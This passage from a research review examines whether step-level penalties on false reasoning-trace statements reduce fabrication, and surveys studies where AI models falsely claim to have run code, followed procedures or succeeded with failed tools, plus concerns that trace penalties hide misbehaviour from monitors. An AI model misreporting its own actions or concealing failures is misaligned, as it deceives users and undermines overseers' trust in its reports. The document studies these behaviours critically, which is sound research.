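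Testing the hypothesis requires counting both false trace statements and fabricated answers. If the traces contain at least as many false statements as before, the penalty has failed and the answers don't test the hypothesis. If the traces contain fewer but the model fabricates answers as often as before, carry-over and habit were probably both small, unless the penalty also did some harm that cancelled the gain. If both counts fall, separating carry-over from habit still requires comparing both models' answers after the same trace, and none of the three groups reports those answers.

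Results also depend on how false trace statements are counted. Longer traces are less likely to be fully grounded, so a penalty that only shortens traces will raise the share that are. Measuring the share of ungrounded sentences instead avoids this problem.

### From sentence scores to token rewards

Li and Ng propose a method called FSPO (factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization). It splits each trace into sentences and compares them with Wikipedia passages about the question, using HHEM-2.1, a small model that judges whether a text supports a sentence. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it, and 0 if they do neither, as with remarks such as "Wait". The reward for the response is

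R = R_answer + average sentence score

where R_answer is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO turns R into an advantage as usual. FSPO then reverses the sign wherever a sentence and its response disagree, so a false sentence in a response with a positive advantage gets a negative one, and a true sentence in a response with a negative advantage gets a positive one.

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, use a coarser signal. GPT-4o-mini breaks the trace into "atomic facts", meaning single checkable claims, and looks for support for each in Wikipedia. The reward is

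R = format + answer + share of facts supported

The format term is 1 if the response has the required layout and −1 if it doesn't. The answer term is 2 for a right answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. Every token in the response gets the same advantage.

FaithRL, the method of Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, scores sentences individually but only after a right answer, when a grounded sentence earns 1 and an ungrounded one −1. After a wrong answer, every token earns −1. The advantage is a token's reward minus the average over the group's trace tokens. (FaithRL also deducts points for repetition and resamples some traces.)

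A model might give four responses to the earlier question about Vienna's river, each with two sentences in its trace that make factual claims. Response A answers the Danube after two true sentences. Response B also answers the Danube, after one true sentence and one false one, "The Danube rises in Austria". Response C answers the Rhine after one true and one false sentence, and response D answers the Rhine after two false ones.

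FSPO's rewards are 2, 1, 0 and −1, which give advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 before any reversal. KnowRL's rewards are 4, 3.5, 0.5 and 0, which give 1.13, 0.85, −0.85 and −1.13. Under FaithRL, if the sentences are equally long, the average token reward is −0.25. Responses B and C show how the methods differ:

| Sentence | Outcome only | FSPO | KnowRL | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True sentence, right answer (B) | +1 | +0.45 | +0.85 | +1.25 |
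| False sentence, right answer (B) | +1 | −0.45 | +0.85 | −0.75 |
| True sentence, wrong answer (C) | −1 | +0.45 | −0.85 | −0.75 |
| False sentence, wrong answer (C) | −1 | −0.45 | −0.85 | −0.75 |

(FaithRL doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so only the signs are comparable across columns.)

KnowRL still reinforces the false sentence about the Danube, though slightly less than it reinforces the sentences in response A. It scores each trace as a whole and favours the more accurate ones, so it isn't strictly a step-level penalty.

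In FSPO and KnowRL, the trace score also changes the reward for the answer. Under FSPO, a wrong answer after an entirely true trace earns a total of 1, while a right answer after an entirely false trace earns 0. If the group's average reward is between 0 and 1, training can make the wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely. The two trained models then differ in how both their answers and their traces were rewarded. FaithRL avoids this by always basing the reward for the answer's tokens on the answer alone.

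### Better scores without fewer fabrications

Li and Ng trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B and one of Llama-3.1-8B. They used 2,000 questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, plus about 8,000 maths problems with the ordinary outcome-only reward. The base version of Qwen improved from 38.2% to 58.4% truthful answers on TruthfulQA, and from 48.0% to 83.0% correct answers on HaluEval-QA. The other two models also improved on both tests.

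These figures compare trained models with untrained ones, so they don't isolate the effect of the penalty. To isolate it, Li and Ng trained two controls from the base version of Qwen on the same mixture of questions. One used plain GRPO with only the answer reward. The other added the average sentence score to the reward but left out the sign reversal. FSPO scored higher than both throughout training on HaluEval-QA and on a set of maths problems, though Li and Ng report this only as curves. FSPO's traces were also more factual than those of plain GRPO and about as long, so shorter output can't explain the difference.

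This is the best-controlled comparison of the three. But on HaluEval-QA the model only chooses between two given answers, so it may get better at recognizing false answers without producing fewer of its own. TruthfulQA would have been a closer test of fabrication because the model writes the answer itself, but Li and Ng report no outcome-only control for it.

Accuracy on HaluEval-QA rose as the number of factual questions increased to 2,000, but results with 4,000 and 8,000 were mediocre. If the penalty worked by gradually training the model out of making false statements, the larger sets should have helped at least as much. However, they also changed the balance between factual and maths questions, which may have affected the results.

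Ren and colleagues measured wrong answers and refusals separately. They trained two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models, a distilled R1 and Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview, on open-domain factual questions matched with Wikipedia articles. Before training, the distilled R1 got 5 of 300 SimpleQA questions right, got 234 wrong and declined 61. After training, it again got 5 right but got 173 wrong and declined 122, so all of the improvement came from refusals.

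A refusal can certainly replace a fabrication, so this is a real gain. It remains to be shown that the reward for true traces caused it. Ren and colleagues trained the same model with different parts of the reward, and the results (in percent) point elsewhere:

| Reward used in training | SimpleQA: wrong | SimpleQA: refused | ChineseSimpleQA: wrong | ChineseSimpleQA: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
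| Format only | 74.00 | 24.00 | 74.33 | 20.00 |
| Format and trace facts | 80.67 | 17.33 | 75.33 | 17.33 |
| Format and answer | 60.67 | 37.33 | 41.00 | 55.00 |
| All three | 57.67 | 40.67 | 58.33 | 35.00 |
| All three, but refusals earn −1 | 78.67 | 20.33 | 84.33 | 8.67 |

Without an answer reward, rewarding true facts in the trace made wrong answers somewhat more common. One reason may be that a trace with no facts gets a fact score of 0, the same as a trace whose facts are all false. The model therefore has an incentive to state facts even when it knows little about the question, and this reward does nothing to favour a refusal. The training did improve accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 47.47%, compared with 39.39% for the format reward alone.

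The answer reward alone, by contrast, reduced wrong answers on both tests. Adding the trace reward lowered the wrong-answer rate by another 3 points on SimpleQA, which is within the noise for samples of 300 questions (the standard error of the difference is about 4 points). On ChineseSimpleQA, it raised the rate by 17 points. When refusals earned −1, most of the improvement disappeared even with the trace reward in place.

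Ren and colleagues also compared KnowRL with TruthRL, which rewards a right answer with 1, a refusal with 0 and a wrong answer with −1, and ignores the trace. With five sampled answers per question, the models trained with KnowRL gave 2 to 9 percentage points fewer wrong answers. But KnowRL's answer reward also favours refusals more strongly. Guessing has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the model has more than a two-thirds chance of being right, compared with one half under TruthRL. The drop in wrong answers could therefore come from the trace reward, the stronger incentive to refuse, or both.

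### Worse traces, better answers

Nie and colleagues studied groundedness instead of truth. Their models had to answer each question from a passage supplied with it. They trained a distilled R1 with 1.5 billion parameters and two Qwen3 models on 8,000 questions, then tested them on five sets of questions with passages.

Before this training, the models answered questions about news articles from NewsQA. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether each trace sentence and each answer was grounded. In the distilled R1, 67.4% of answers were grounded but only 6% of traces were fully grounded. For Qwen3-1.7B the figures were 92.0% and 28.35%.

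These figures alone limit how often an ungrounded sentence in a trace can make the answer ungrounded. Even if every fully grounded trace of the distilled R1 led to a grounded answer, at least 65% of its traces with an ungrounded sentence must have done so too. For Qwen3-1.7B, the minimum is 89%.

Many trace sentences have little effect on the answer, so Nie and colleagues also looked for the ones that matter. They removed sentences one at a time and measured how much less predictable the answer became. They took the sentence with the largest effect, found the earlier sentence that mattered most to it, and repeated this until they reached the passage. The resulting chain was fully grounded in 39.11% of the distilled R1's traces. In at least 46% of the traces, the chain contained an ungrounded sentence but the answer was still grounded, so even an error on the path to the answer often doesn't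 make the answer ungrounded.

After training, Nie and colleagues compared FaithRL with outcome-only GRPO and with a version of FSPO they had adapted so that the model could see the passage. The table gives averages over the five test sets. "Overlap" is the F1 score, which measures how many words the answer shares with the reference answer.

| Model | Measure | Untrained | Outcome-only GRPO | FSPO | FaithRL |
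|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1, 1.5B | Grounded answers (%) | 66.20 | 77.29 | 69.50 | 79.77 |
| | Overlap | 44.87 | 38.71 | 54.17 | 62.28 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Grounded answers (%) | 81.32 | 80.00 | 81.69 | 83.54 |
| | Overlap | 60.21 | 63.73 | 61.54 | 65.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Grounded answers (%) | 90.12 | 81.80 | 90.18 | 91.46 |
| | Overlap | 69.25 | 69.90 | 69.45 | 73.69 |

Outcome-only training improved the distilled R1's answers by 11 percentage points. On NewsQA, its grounded answers rose from 67.40% to 74.32% during this training, but its traces became less grounded. If errors in the trace were the main source of errors in the answer, the answers should have become less grounded too.

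This doesn't rule out carry-over, because only 6% of traces were fully grounded to begin with. If an ungrounded trace raises the chance of an ungrounded answer by 25 percentage points, making all of those traces ungrounded would have raised the rate of ungrounded answers by only 1.5 points. The model could easily offset that by learning to copy answers from the passage more accurately.

It is also unclear how much worse the traces became. Nie and colleagues plot the decline for one model on one test set. Their curve shows the share of traces that are fully grounded, which also depends on trace length. They report the share of ungrounded sentences for the untrained model and for FaithRL, but not for GRPO.

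Outcome-only training lowered Qwen3-1.7B's grounded answers by 8 points and Qwen3-0.6B's by about 1, whereas the distilled R1's increased. If the training taught a habit, we would expect a drop like Qwen3-1.7B's, but not the distilled R1's gain. Because the two clear results are in opposite directions, these models don't show that outcome-only training generally makes answers less grounded.

Even the drop in Qwen3-1.7B is hard to interpret. On SQuAD, a test where each answer is a phrase from the passage, grounded answers fell from 93.40% to 79.56%, but word overlap with the reference answers rose from 73.48 to 76.90. One explanation is that the answers got shorter. If the reference answer is "Danube", the sentence "The Danube flows through Vienna" scores about 0.4, while the single word scores 1. A model that learns to answer in one word can gain overlap while getting more questions wrong.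 The judge also had a separate grade for answers that didn't attempt the question, but Nie and colleagues report only the share it marked as grounded, so some of the drop may have come from refusals instead of fabrications.

FaithRL did better than outcome-only GRPO on all three models. On Qwen3-1.7B, however, most of its 10-point lead is due to GRPO making the model worse. FaithRL gained 1.3 points over the untrained model, while ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own correct responses gained 0.9.

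### Penalties without the second attempt

FaithRL also changes which responses the model trains on. When HHEM-2.1 finds an ungrounded sentence, the software cuts the trace just before it and has the model continue from the grounded part. Both versions go into the group, so training compares two continuations of the same text, much like the resampling experiments described earlier. In the distilled R1, the new version earned a higher reward than the original 83% of the time, although 61% of the new versions still contained an ungrounded statement, compared with 88% of the originals.

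When Nie and colleagues removed the resampling and kept the step penalties, the distilled R1's rate of grounded answers fell from 79.77% to 67.19%, which is 10 points below outcome-only GRPO and only 1 point above the untrained model. On NewsQA the rate was 58.92%, well below the untrained model's 67.40%. Overlap did improve, to 54.31, so the model learned something from this training.

The experiment lacks a control that combines resampling with an outcome-only reward. Without it, we can't tell whether the step penalties contributed to the gain or reduced it. If the effects of resampling and step penalties were additive, this control would reach about 90%, 10 points more than the full method. They probably aren't additive, since the new continuations may be useful only when a sentence-level reward distinguishes them from the old ones.

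The choice of verifier matters as much. Nie and colleagues replaced HHEM-2.1 with Qwen3-8B and left the rest of the method unchanged. The share of grounded answers then averaged 76.40% for the distilled R1, 76.05% for Qwen3-0.6B and 83.36% for Qwen3-1.7B. The two Qwen3 models ended up 5 to 7 points below their untrained versions. Changing the verifier turned a gain into a loss, which suggests that penalizing ungrounded sentences doesn't reliably make answers more grounded, unless the second verifier was very inaccurate.

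To check the verifier, HHEM-2.1, graduate students annotated 200 of the distilled R1's responses sentence by sentence. Its precision was 86% and its recall was 83%. If those figures refer to ungrounded sentences, about one in seven penalties went to a grounded sentence, and about one in six ungrounded sentences received no penalty. Nie and colleagues don't report the same check for Qwen3-8B.

### Questions built from false steps

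Nie and colleagues argue that an ungrounded step is harmful even when the answer is right, because it can cause errors on other questions. To show this, they took NewsQA responses with a right answer and an ungrounded step. For each response, GPT-5.2 wrote five new questions designed to bring out the same mistake. The model answered each new question five times, and the researchers kept the question with the most errors. On the final set, 59.48% of the distilled R1's answers and 48.75% of Qwen3-1.7B's were ungrounded.

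Choosing the worst of five questions inflates these rates. If the model had a 30% chance of error on every candidate, the worst of the five would, by luck alone, show an average error rate of about 54% over its five answers. Fresh answers to the chosen questions would remove this effect, but the set would still consist of the hardest candidates.

The instructions to GPT-5.2 also made the questions harder by requiring a misleading cue, at least one extra distractor, and a correct answer that takes several steps to find. The model might fail such questions whether or not its earlier trace contained a mistake. A control set would use the same instructions and the same selection, but start from true steps in the same traces. Only the difference in results between the two sets could count as harm linked to the false steps.

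Even that difference wouldn't show that the false step caused the later errors, because one confusion, such as mixing up two people in the article, could cause both.

The researchers also gave the questions to the trained models:

| Grounded answers (%) | Untrained | Outcome-only GRPO | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1, NewsQA | 67.40 | 74.32 | 80.84 |
| Distilled R1, constructed questions | 40.52 | 52.94 | 65.54 |
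| Qwen3-1.7B, NewsQA | 92.00 | 81.68 | 93.16 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, constructed questions | 52.25 | 62.16 | 68.10 |

The untrained model's failures determined which constructed questions stayed in the set, so almost any change to the model should raise its score on them. Outcome-only training raised Qwen3-1.7B's score by 10 points on these questions but lowered it by 10 on NewsQA, which is the kind of reversal this selection produces.

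The comparison between GRPO and FaithRL is fairer, since the researchers used neither model to choose the questions. In the distilled R1, FaithRL leads by 12.6 points on the constructed questions and 6.5 on NewsQA. Nie and colleagues take the larger lead on the constructed questions as evidence that outcome-only training leaves a weakness that ordinary questions don't expose. In Qwen3-1.7B, however, the lead is smaller on the constructed questions (5.9 points) than on NewsQA (11.5).

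### Other differences between the trained models

A step-level penalty changes both the amount and the kind of feedback a model gets. When every response to a question is wrong, outcome-only GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from that question. FSPO's sentence scores still differ between the responses, so a model trained with FSPO learns from these questions, unlike the control model. Li and Ng present this as a benefit, but it confounds a causal test, because any drop in fabricated answers could come from the additional feedback rather than from penalizing false statements.

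Denser feedback may help even when it doesn't depend on truth. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, reward the "depth" of each reasoning step, which they measure by how much the model's predictions change across its later layers. They report that this improves reasoning accuracy compared with standard GRPO, although the reward doesn't depend on whether the step is factually correct. A good control for a truth penalty would therefore shuffle the sentence scores among all the traces in a group, so that the model receives the same number of rewards and penalties but their placement no longer depends on truth.

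Training with a verifier can also add to the model's knowledge. In FSPO and KnowRL, the model is given only the question, while the verifier has the relevant Wikipedia text. Penalizing "Vienna is the capital of Hungary" and rewarding "Vienna is the capital of Austria" trains the model toward the true statement. The outcome-only model gets this information only when the fact affects its answer. Answers might therefore improve because the model has learned more facts, with no change in its tendency to fabricate. To control for this, researchers could turn the facts the verifier checks into extra questions and train the outcome-only model on them. This confound is smaller in FaithRL because the model is also given the passage.

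The models in FaithRL differ most in response length. During training, Qwen3-1.7B wrote an average of 231 tokens per response with FaithRL and 1,805 with GRPO. The limit was 2,048, so at least half of the GRPO responses must have been longer than about 1,560 tokens. Many may have reached the limit before giving an answer, so the GRPO model, which was rewarded only for outcomes, may have spent part of its training learning from unfinished responses. KnowRL's responses also became much shorter during training.

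FaithRL's sentence scores may be one reason the traces were short. There is no neutral score, so a sentence earns −1 unless the verifier finds it grounded. No passage supports a remark such as "Wait, maybe I have the wrong film", so the verifier may treat it like a false claim. Penalizing doubt would shorten the traces and remove a kind of sentence that seemed to help models recover from mistakes in von Recum and colleagues' maths experiments.

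Nie and colleagues also report the share of ungrounded sentences, which doesn't depend on length. In the distilled R1's traces, FaithRL lowered this share from 21.03% to 7.52% when the answer was right and from 40.64% to 13.87% when it was wrong. But the comparison is with the model before training, so any training on questions with passages might have produced some of the improvement.

The models and tasks also limit the conclusions. Most of the trained models have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest, a 14-billion-parameter distilled R1 trained with KnowRL, had no outcome-only control. FaithRL's training used only questions with passages, where an ungrounded answer is usually a misreading. Inventing a date when there is no document is a different problem, because the model can't find the right date in the prompt.

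Nie and colleagues tested the distilled R1 on two sets of questions without passages. On TruthfulQA, FaithRL scored 39.71% and GRPO 33.29%, but a model trained on a larger model's responses, with no step penalty, scored 41.14%. On HaluEval-QA, FaithRL and GRPO both scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

Penalized traces may also merely stop showing a problem that is still there, as OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) warns.

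### Who could run the test

That risk makes developers reluctant to penalize the traces of their most capable models. OpenAI recommends against strong training pressure on such traces so that they stay useful for detecting misbehaviour. Its policy is to avoid grading traces during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that effective monitoring depends on how reliably a model's reasoning and actions reveal mistakes or unsafe behaviour.

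According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, graders had access to the traces in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. Those runs could substitute for the test only if the graders lowered scores for false trace statements and OpenAI has a matching run in which the graders didn't see the traces.

Outside researchers can run the test only on open-weight models, but the missing controls would take little compute at the model sizes studied so far. Li and Ng's training took about 24 hours on four GPUs, and each of Nie and colleagues' FaithRL runs took between 26 and 33 GPU hours. With similar compute, researchers could train a model with resampling but no penalties, or with shuffled sentence scores. They could then give all the trained models the same traces and count the fabrications that follow.

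## Testing claims of actions that never happened

Every experiment so far relies on verifiers to decide which statements are false, and verifiers make mistakes. Testing a model's claims about its own actions avoids much of this problem. When a model claims to have run code or searched the web, researchers can check the claim against a log of every tool call. If the model has no tools, any such claim is false.

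Researchers can also easily find the claim in the trace, the answer or both. The true alternative, "I can't run code here", requires no knowledge that the model might lack, so corrections are easier to interpret than they were for obscure facts, where supplying the truth could give the answer away.

### What the logs can settle

An agent's claim that it took an action can be simple to check against its tool calls. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios* (2026), one agent wrote in an email that it had attached a handbook, but its call to the email tool contained no attachment. Another described a reservation page without taking the snapshot it needed to see the page, then created two calendar events from the unverified details.

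People who read only an agent's answer often miss invented actions. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) describes a program that compares agents' answers with their logged tool calls and the results those calls should return. The program's verdict differed from the majority verdict of three human annotators on 18 of 85 runs. The tool results supported the program's verdict in 16 of those 18 runs and the annotators' verdict in none. In eight of the 18, the agent had called no tool but described a plausible result.

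The choice of check can also hide a causal effect. Gurram changed one argument in an agent's first tool call, for example replacing London with Manchester, and compared the run with an unaltered run of the same task. By the program's count, wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Three language models judging the same answers without the tool results found a rise of only 2.5 points. (The experiment corrupts a tool result rather than a statement in the trace, so it doesn't measure carry-over.)

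A log doesn't show whether the answer claims an action, so someone still has to read the answer. Gurram's automatic rule for spotting such claims was rarely wrong when it flagged one, but it missed about a third of the claims that a language model flagged.

The software around a model can also keep a tool call from running. Across 13 agents, the rule flagged invented tool results in 0 to 42.5% of runs, depending on the agent. Among the nine proprietary models, 469 runs contained no executed call. In 462 of these, the model had written a tool call and a final answer together, and the software accepted the answer without running the call. The models had tried to use a tool, but they also made up its result. Researchers should therefore log attempted calls as well as completed ones.

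### Transluce's o3 transcripts

The best-known report of invented actions is *Investigating truthfulness in a prerelease o3 model*, which the research organisation Transluce published in April 2025. Transluce tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 that had no access to tools. Its researchers talked to the model, had AI agents hold many more conversations with it, and searched the transcripts for false claims. In one conversation, o3 claimed to have used Python to find a prime number. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 blamed a copying mistake. In 71 transcripts, it claimed to have run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

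That count comes from conversations meant to draw out such claims, so it doesn't measure how often they occur in ordinary use. Transluce also found that OpenAI's o-series reasoning models made false claims about using code more often than its GPT models. But the two series differ in many ways besides whether they write a reasoning trace, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the difference.

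Transluce proposed several explanations, including two that don't require false statements in the trace. One is that outcome-only training may not reward a model for admitting that it can't do something, which is close to the learned-habit hypothesis. The other is that the model no longer sees its traces from earlier turns of the conversation, so when a user asks how it got an answer, it has to reconstruct what it did and may invent a method.

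The test conditions could also have contributed. OpenAI's system card for o3 describes a model that uses tools during its reasoning. When tested without tools, o3 may have continued to answer as if it had them.

Outside researchers couldn't decide between these explanations because OpenAI hid o3's raw reasoning traces. They couldn't check a trace for the invented action, edit that part, or restore a trace from an earlier turn. They also couldn't retrain the model with a different reward.

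### A grader that cannot see the reasoning

Halstead and Westover make a more specific argument about the reward, which concerns how OpenAI trained its o-series models. The method, called "deliberative alignment", first teaches a model to reason about the company's written rules, then uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that follow them. In the second stage, the grader receives the answer but not the reasoning trace.

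A model asked to follow a particular procedure may instead reach an answer by a shortcut. It can then start again, admit the shortcut, or falsely claim that it followed the procedure. The grader can't tell the false claim from a true one, so if the answer looks right, the false claim scores higher than the admission. If the answer is wrong, an admission might reduce the penalty. Halstead and Westover therefore expect models to make such claims mainly when they are confident that the full procedure would have given the same answer.

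Halstead and Westover tested this with a short program that looks for the factors of 6,340,427 by trying each possible divisor in turn. They told the model to carry out every step and then report whether it had skipped any. The number is 1861 × 3407, but o3-mini usually concluded that it was prime and often claimed to have skipped nothing. When they removed a code comment implying that the number was prime, o3-mini still got the answer wrong but claimed much less often to have skipped nothing. They give no counts for this comparison.

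They do give counts for two other models. According to Halstead and Westover, OpenAI left the reinforcement-learning stage of deliberative alignment out of o1-preview's training but included it in o1's. They collected about 30 responses per model for each of five prompts:

| Prompt | o1-preview: admitted | o1-preview: false claim | o1: admitted | o1: false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code comment gives the expected output | 19 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
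| Same comment, clearer question about skipped numbers | 19 | 9 | 0 | 30 |
| Comment implies that the number is prime | 11 | 12 | 1 | 26 |
| No comment, same question as above | 3 | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| No comment, answer and self-assessment in separate parts | 8 | 22 | 2 | 28 |

The remaining responses made no clear claim or hit a usage limit. In total, o1-preview made the false claim in 61 of 151 responses (40%) and o1 in 123 of 150 (82%). Halstead and Westover report 6.7% and 27% in their text, which don't match their counts.

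The difference between the models is in the direction the researchers predicted, and it appears with every prompt. But they acknowledge that o1 may also have had other training that o1-preview lacked. The wording of the question also matters a great deal, since adding "up to the square root of the input" raised o1's false claims from 9 to 30.

The results support their prediction about confidence less well. The third and fourth prompts differ only in the comment, and the prediction was that removing it would make false claims less common. Instead, false claims rose from 12 to 15 in o1-preview and from 26 to 30 in o1, while o1-preview's admissions fell from 11 to 3. The samples are small, so these changes could be due to chance, but they don't reproduce what Halstead and Westover saw in o3-mini.

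In the main o3-mini example, according to the trace summary, the model noticed that it had skipped steps and then decided to tell the user otherwise. If that summary is accurate, the answer was false even though the trace was truthful about the shortcut. Carry-over can't explain such a case, and a penalty on false trace statements wouldn't catch it. To catch it, the grader would have to compare the answer with the trace.

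Halstead and Westover call the behaviour deception, but also consider whether the model was confused about which instructions took priority. Yu and colleagues point out that a false or self-contradictory answer doesn't establish intent. To show that a model is being strategic, researchers would need to change its incentives or what it knows and see whether its claims change.

### Invented tools after maths training

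*The Reasoning Trap*, whose tool-training results appeared in the discussion of crossovers, also tests whether training on tasks without tools has the same effect. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on school maths problems from GSM8K and tested it during training. The test consists of 296 requests that need a tool the model doesn't have, such as looking up a restaurant's address. As the model got better at maths, its "tool hallucination" rate also rose, though the paper reports the rise only as a curve.

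This result is relevant to the learned habit because the change appeared on requests unlike any in the training. The researchers also found that maths training had changed the model's activations more on tool requests than on maths problems. But they didn't train a second model with a penalty on false statements in the trace, so the rise could come from some other effect of the training.

The scoring also makes it unclear what increased. The judge, DeepSeek-R1, had instructions to count any direct answer as a hallucination, even if the model never claimed to have used a tool. Maths training always rewards giving an answer, so it could raise the hallucination score by making the model less likely to admit it can't help. A separate count of answers in which the model claims to have called a tool would show whether invented actions had become more common.

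The same problem affects one of the attempted remedies. The researchers told the model trained to think and use tools not to use any tools it hadn't been given, and its hallucination rate fell only from 90.2% to 87.5%. A model could follow that instruction by making up an answer directly, and the judge would still count it as a hallucination.

Turning thinking on without further training had a much smaller effect when the model had no tools:

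| Model | No tools, thinking off | No tools, thinking on | Irrelevant tool, thinking off | Irrelevant tool, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 5.4% | 36.2% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1% | 8.8% | 46.6% | 50.7% |

When the prompt offered no tools, Qwen3-8B's hallucinations rose by about four responses out of 296, which is well within chance. The increase was larger when the prompt offered one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. But the judge also counted a call to the irrelevant tool as a hallucination, even though the model did make that call. The prompts in this test may also have differed, because the researchers wrote separate versions for reasoning and non-reasoning models.

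Switching thinking on is closer to a test of carry-over than of a habit, though it has the same confounds as the earlier on-off comparisons. Models can also invent actions without a reasoning trace. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write one, was asked to use a tool it didn't have. It claimed to have used the tool and gave a restaurant's address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

The largest effect in *The Reasoning Trap* is the 49-point gap between training with and without a thinking step. The version trained with thinking learned the task better, with a final reward of 0.45 compared with 0.28. Each training problem required tools, so a model that learned the task well also learned to call tools more readily. Comparing checkpoints with the same reward would remove the difference in how well the two versions learned the task.

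### False reports in newer models

More recent models still make false claims about what their tools did, although the rate depends strongly on the prompt. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed six models a tool call that had visibly failed and asked for a response. With ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 5 falsely claimed success in 34.0% of responses and GPT-5.6 Terra in 25.0%.

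Most of these claims came in response to prompts that pressured the model to make them. The first three models tested, which include Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, made such claims at an overall rate of 28.5%. The rate was 85.0% when the prompt required a choice between fixed options, also high when the prompt encouraged the model to conceal the failure, and near zero for the other three kinds of prompt. The tasks also differed between the kinds of prompt, so the wording may not be the only cause of these differences.

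Models give dishonest answers more often when a tool fails without reporting it. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash call a tool that always returned unusable data. When the tool reported an error, the model never gave a dishonest answer. When it reported success but returned "[REDACTED]" in place of the value, 45.3% of answers were dishonest. The dishonest category includes answers that repeat the unusable text as if it were the value, as well as answers that invent a value.

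Across all types of failure, the rate was 14.10%. It fell to 0.87% when the model had to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked. If training has taught the model to cover up failures, this one extra line in the response suppressed most of that behavior here.

In both experiments the model did call a tool, so its false claims concern the result. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes cases closer to Transluce's. In one, Gemini 3 Flash called no tools even though its instructions required a verification tool. In another, the researchers had removed the tool for reading a student's application, and Gemini 3 Flash still reported what it had found "upon reviewing the application details". These are individual cases, so they don't show how often this happens. None of this work on newer models tests whether a false claim in the trace caused the one in the answer.

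### Keep or discard earlier traces

If the discarded-trace explanation is right, a model that can see its earlier trace should invent fewer accounts of how it reached an earlier answer. The closest existing test is *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, in which Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose a secret word and answer guesses about its letters. The model could choose the word in its trace, but in the ordinary chat setting the trace disappeared before the next turn.

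Suppose the visible letters are "_ a _ e" and the model has chosen either "game" or "cake", with equal probability. The user guesses the letter g. Without the earlier trace, the model sees exactly the same text in both cases, so it says yes with the same probability p. That is right with probability p if the word was "game" and 1 − p if it was "cake":

½p + ½(1 − p) = ½

The model does no better than a coin toss, however capable it is. Baldelli and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They also tested it by copying the conversation partway through and asking a different question in each copy, either what the word was or whether it was a particular candidate. Ordinary chat models failed to stick to one word. Keeping all the earlier traces can solve the problem, but the amount of text grows rapidly.

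The proof shows that the model can't determine what it chose, but it could still answer that it can't. Baldelli and colleagues ruled out that answer by telling the models to reply only yes or no about each candidate. A test of fabrication has to allow it. Invented actions also differ from a secret word because a model without tools can infer that it ran no code, even if it has no access to its earlier trace.

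Discarded reasoning traces also can't explain the first false claim in a conversation. When o3 first said that it had run Python, the trace for that answer was still in its context. Discarding the trace can only affect what o3 says in later turns.

A direct test would take an open-weight model without tools and collect conversations in which it claims to have run code. The user would then ask how it got the result. Researchers would keep the visible text of the first turn the same and try three versions of that turn's reasoning trace: the original, none, and one of similar length that the model wrote for another question. If the model repeated the false claim in 30% of replies with its own trace, 70% with none and 65% with the unrelated one, its own trace would reduce the rate by 40 points. The content of that trace would account for 35 of those points, and having any trace there would account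 for the other 5.

The researchers should also separate the original traces by content. A trace containing "I can't run this, so I'll estimate" should help the model be honest, while one containing a pretend run and its output could make the false claim more likely. The second effect would be carry-over from one turn to the next.

Whether a model can see its earlier reasoning traces can change how much it reasons in the current turn. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), Qwen3-8B wrote about 3,600 characters of new reasoning per turn when it could see its earlier traces and about 8,300 when it couldn't. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), by contrast, a model stopped reasoning step by step when it could no longer see its earlier traces. Researchers therefore need to record the length of the new trace and repeat the test with that length fixed.

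Tests for false claims of action also need several models. In *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) deleted the reasoning traces from earlier turns of long tool-using tasks but kept the actions and their results. Depending on the model and task set, success fell by as much as 51.3 points or rose by 3.9. They measured completed tasks and repeated calls, but the same setup could also measure false claims if researchers compared the agents' final messages with the logs.

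A version of this test may be possible with closed models. According to Li and colleagues, OpenAI now returns its traces encrypted and recommends sending them back in later turns. An outside researcher could include or omit the traces without being able to read them.

### Delete the pretend action

The next test checks whether a false claim in the model's reasoning carries over into the answer that follows. Suppose a user asks how long a script takes to run. The model has no tools, but its reasoning includes "Running it now. Output: 3.2 seconds", and it answers "I ran it and it took 3.2 seconds." Researchers would remove the pretend run and everything after it, then let the model continue many times from that point. For comparison, they would also let it continue from just after the pretend run.

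As with other edits, the false claim may return, and the researchers should separately analyse the continuations in which it does. They should also try replacing the pretend run with "I can't run code here". Because that sentence also reminds the model to be honest, they should test the reminder alone by adding it to the user's request in other copies and leaving the pretend run in place.

The answer has two parts to score, the claim to have run the script and the figure of 3.2 seconds. If deleting the pretend run from the trace removes the claim but the model still states a time as fact, the pretend run caused the claim but not the whole fabrication. If both remain, the pretend run wasn't necessary for either. A model that simulates a loop by hand and describes it that way has not made a false claim about what it did.

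### Compare the log, the trace and the answer

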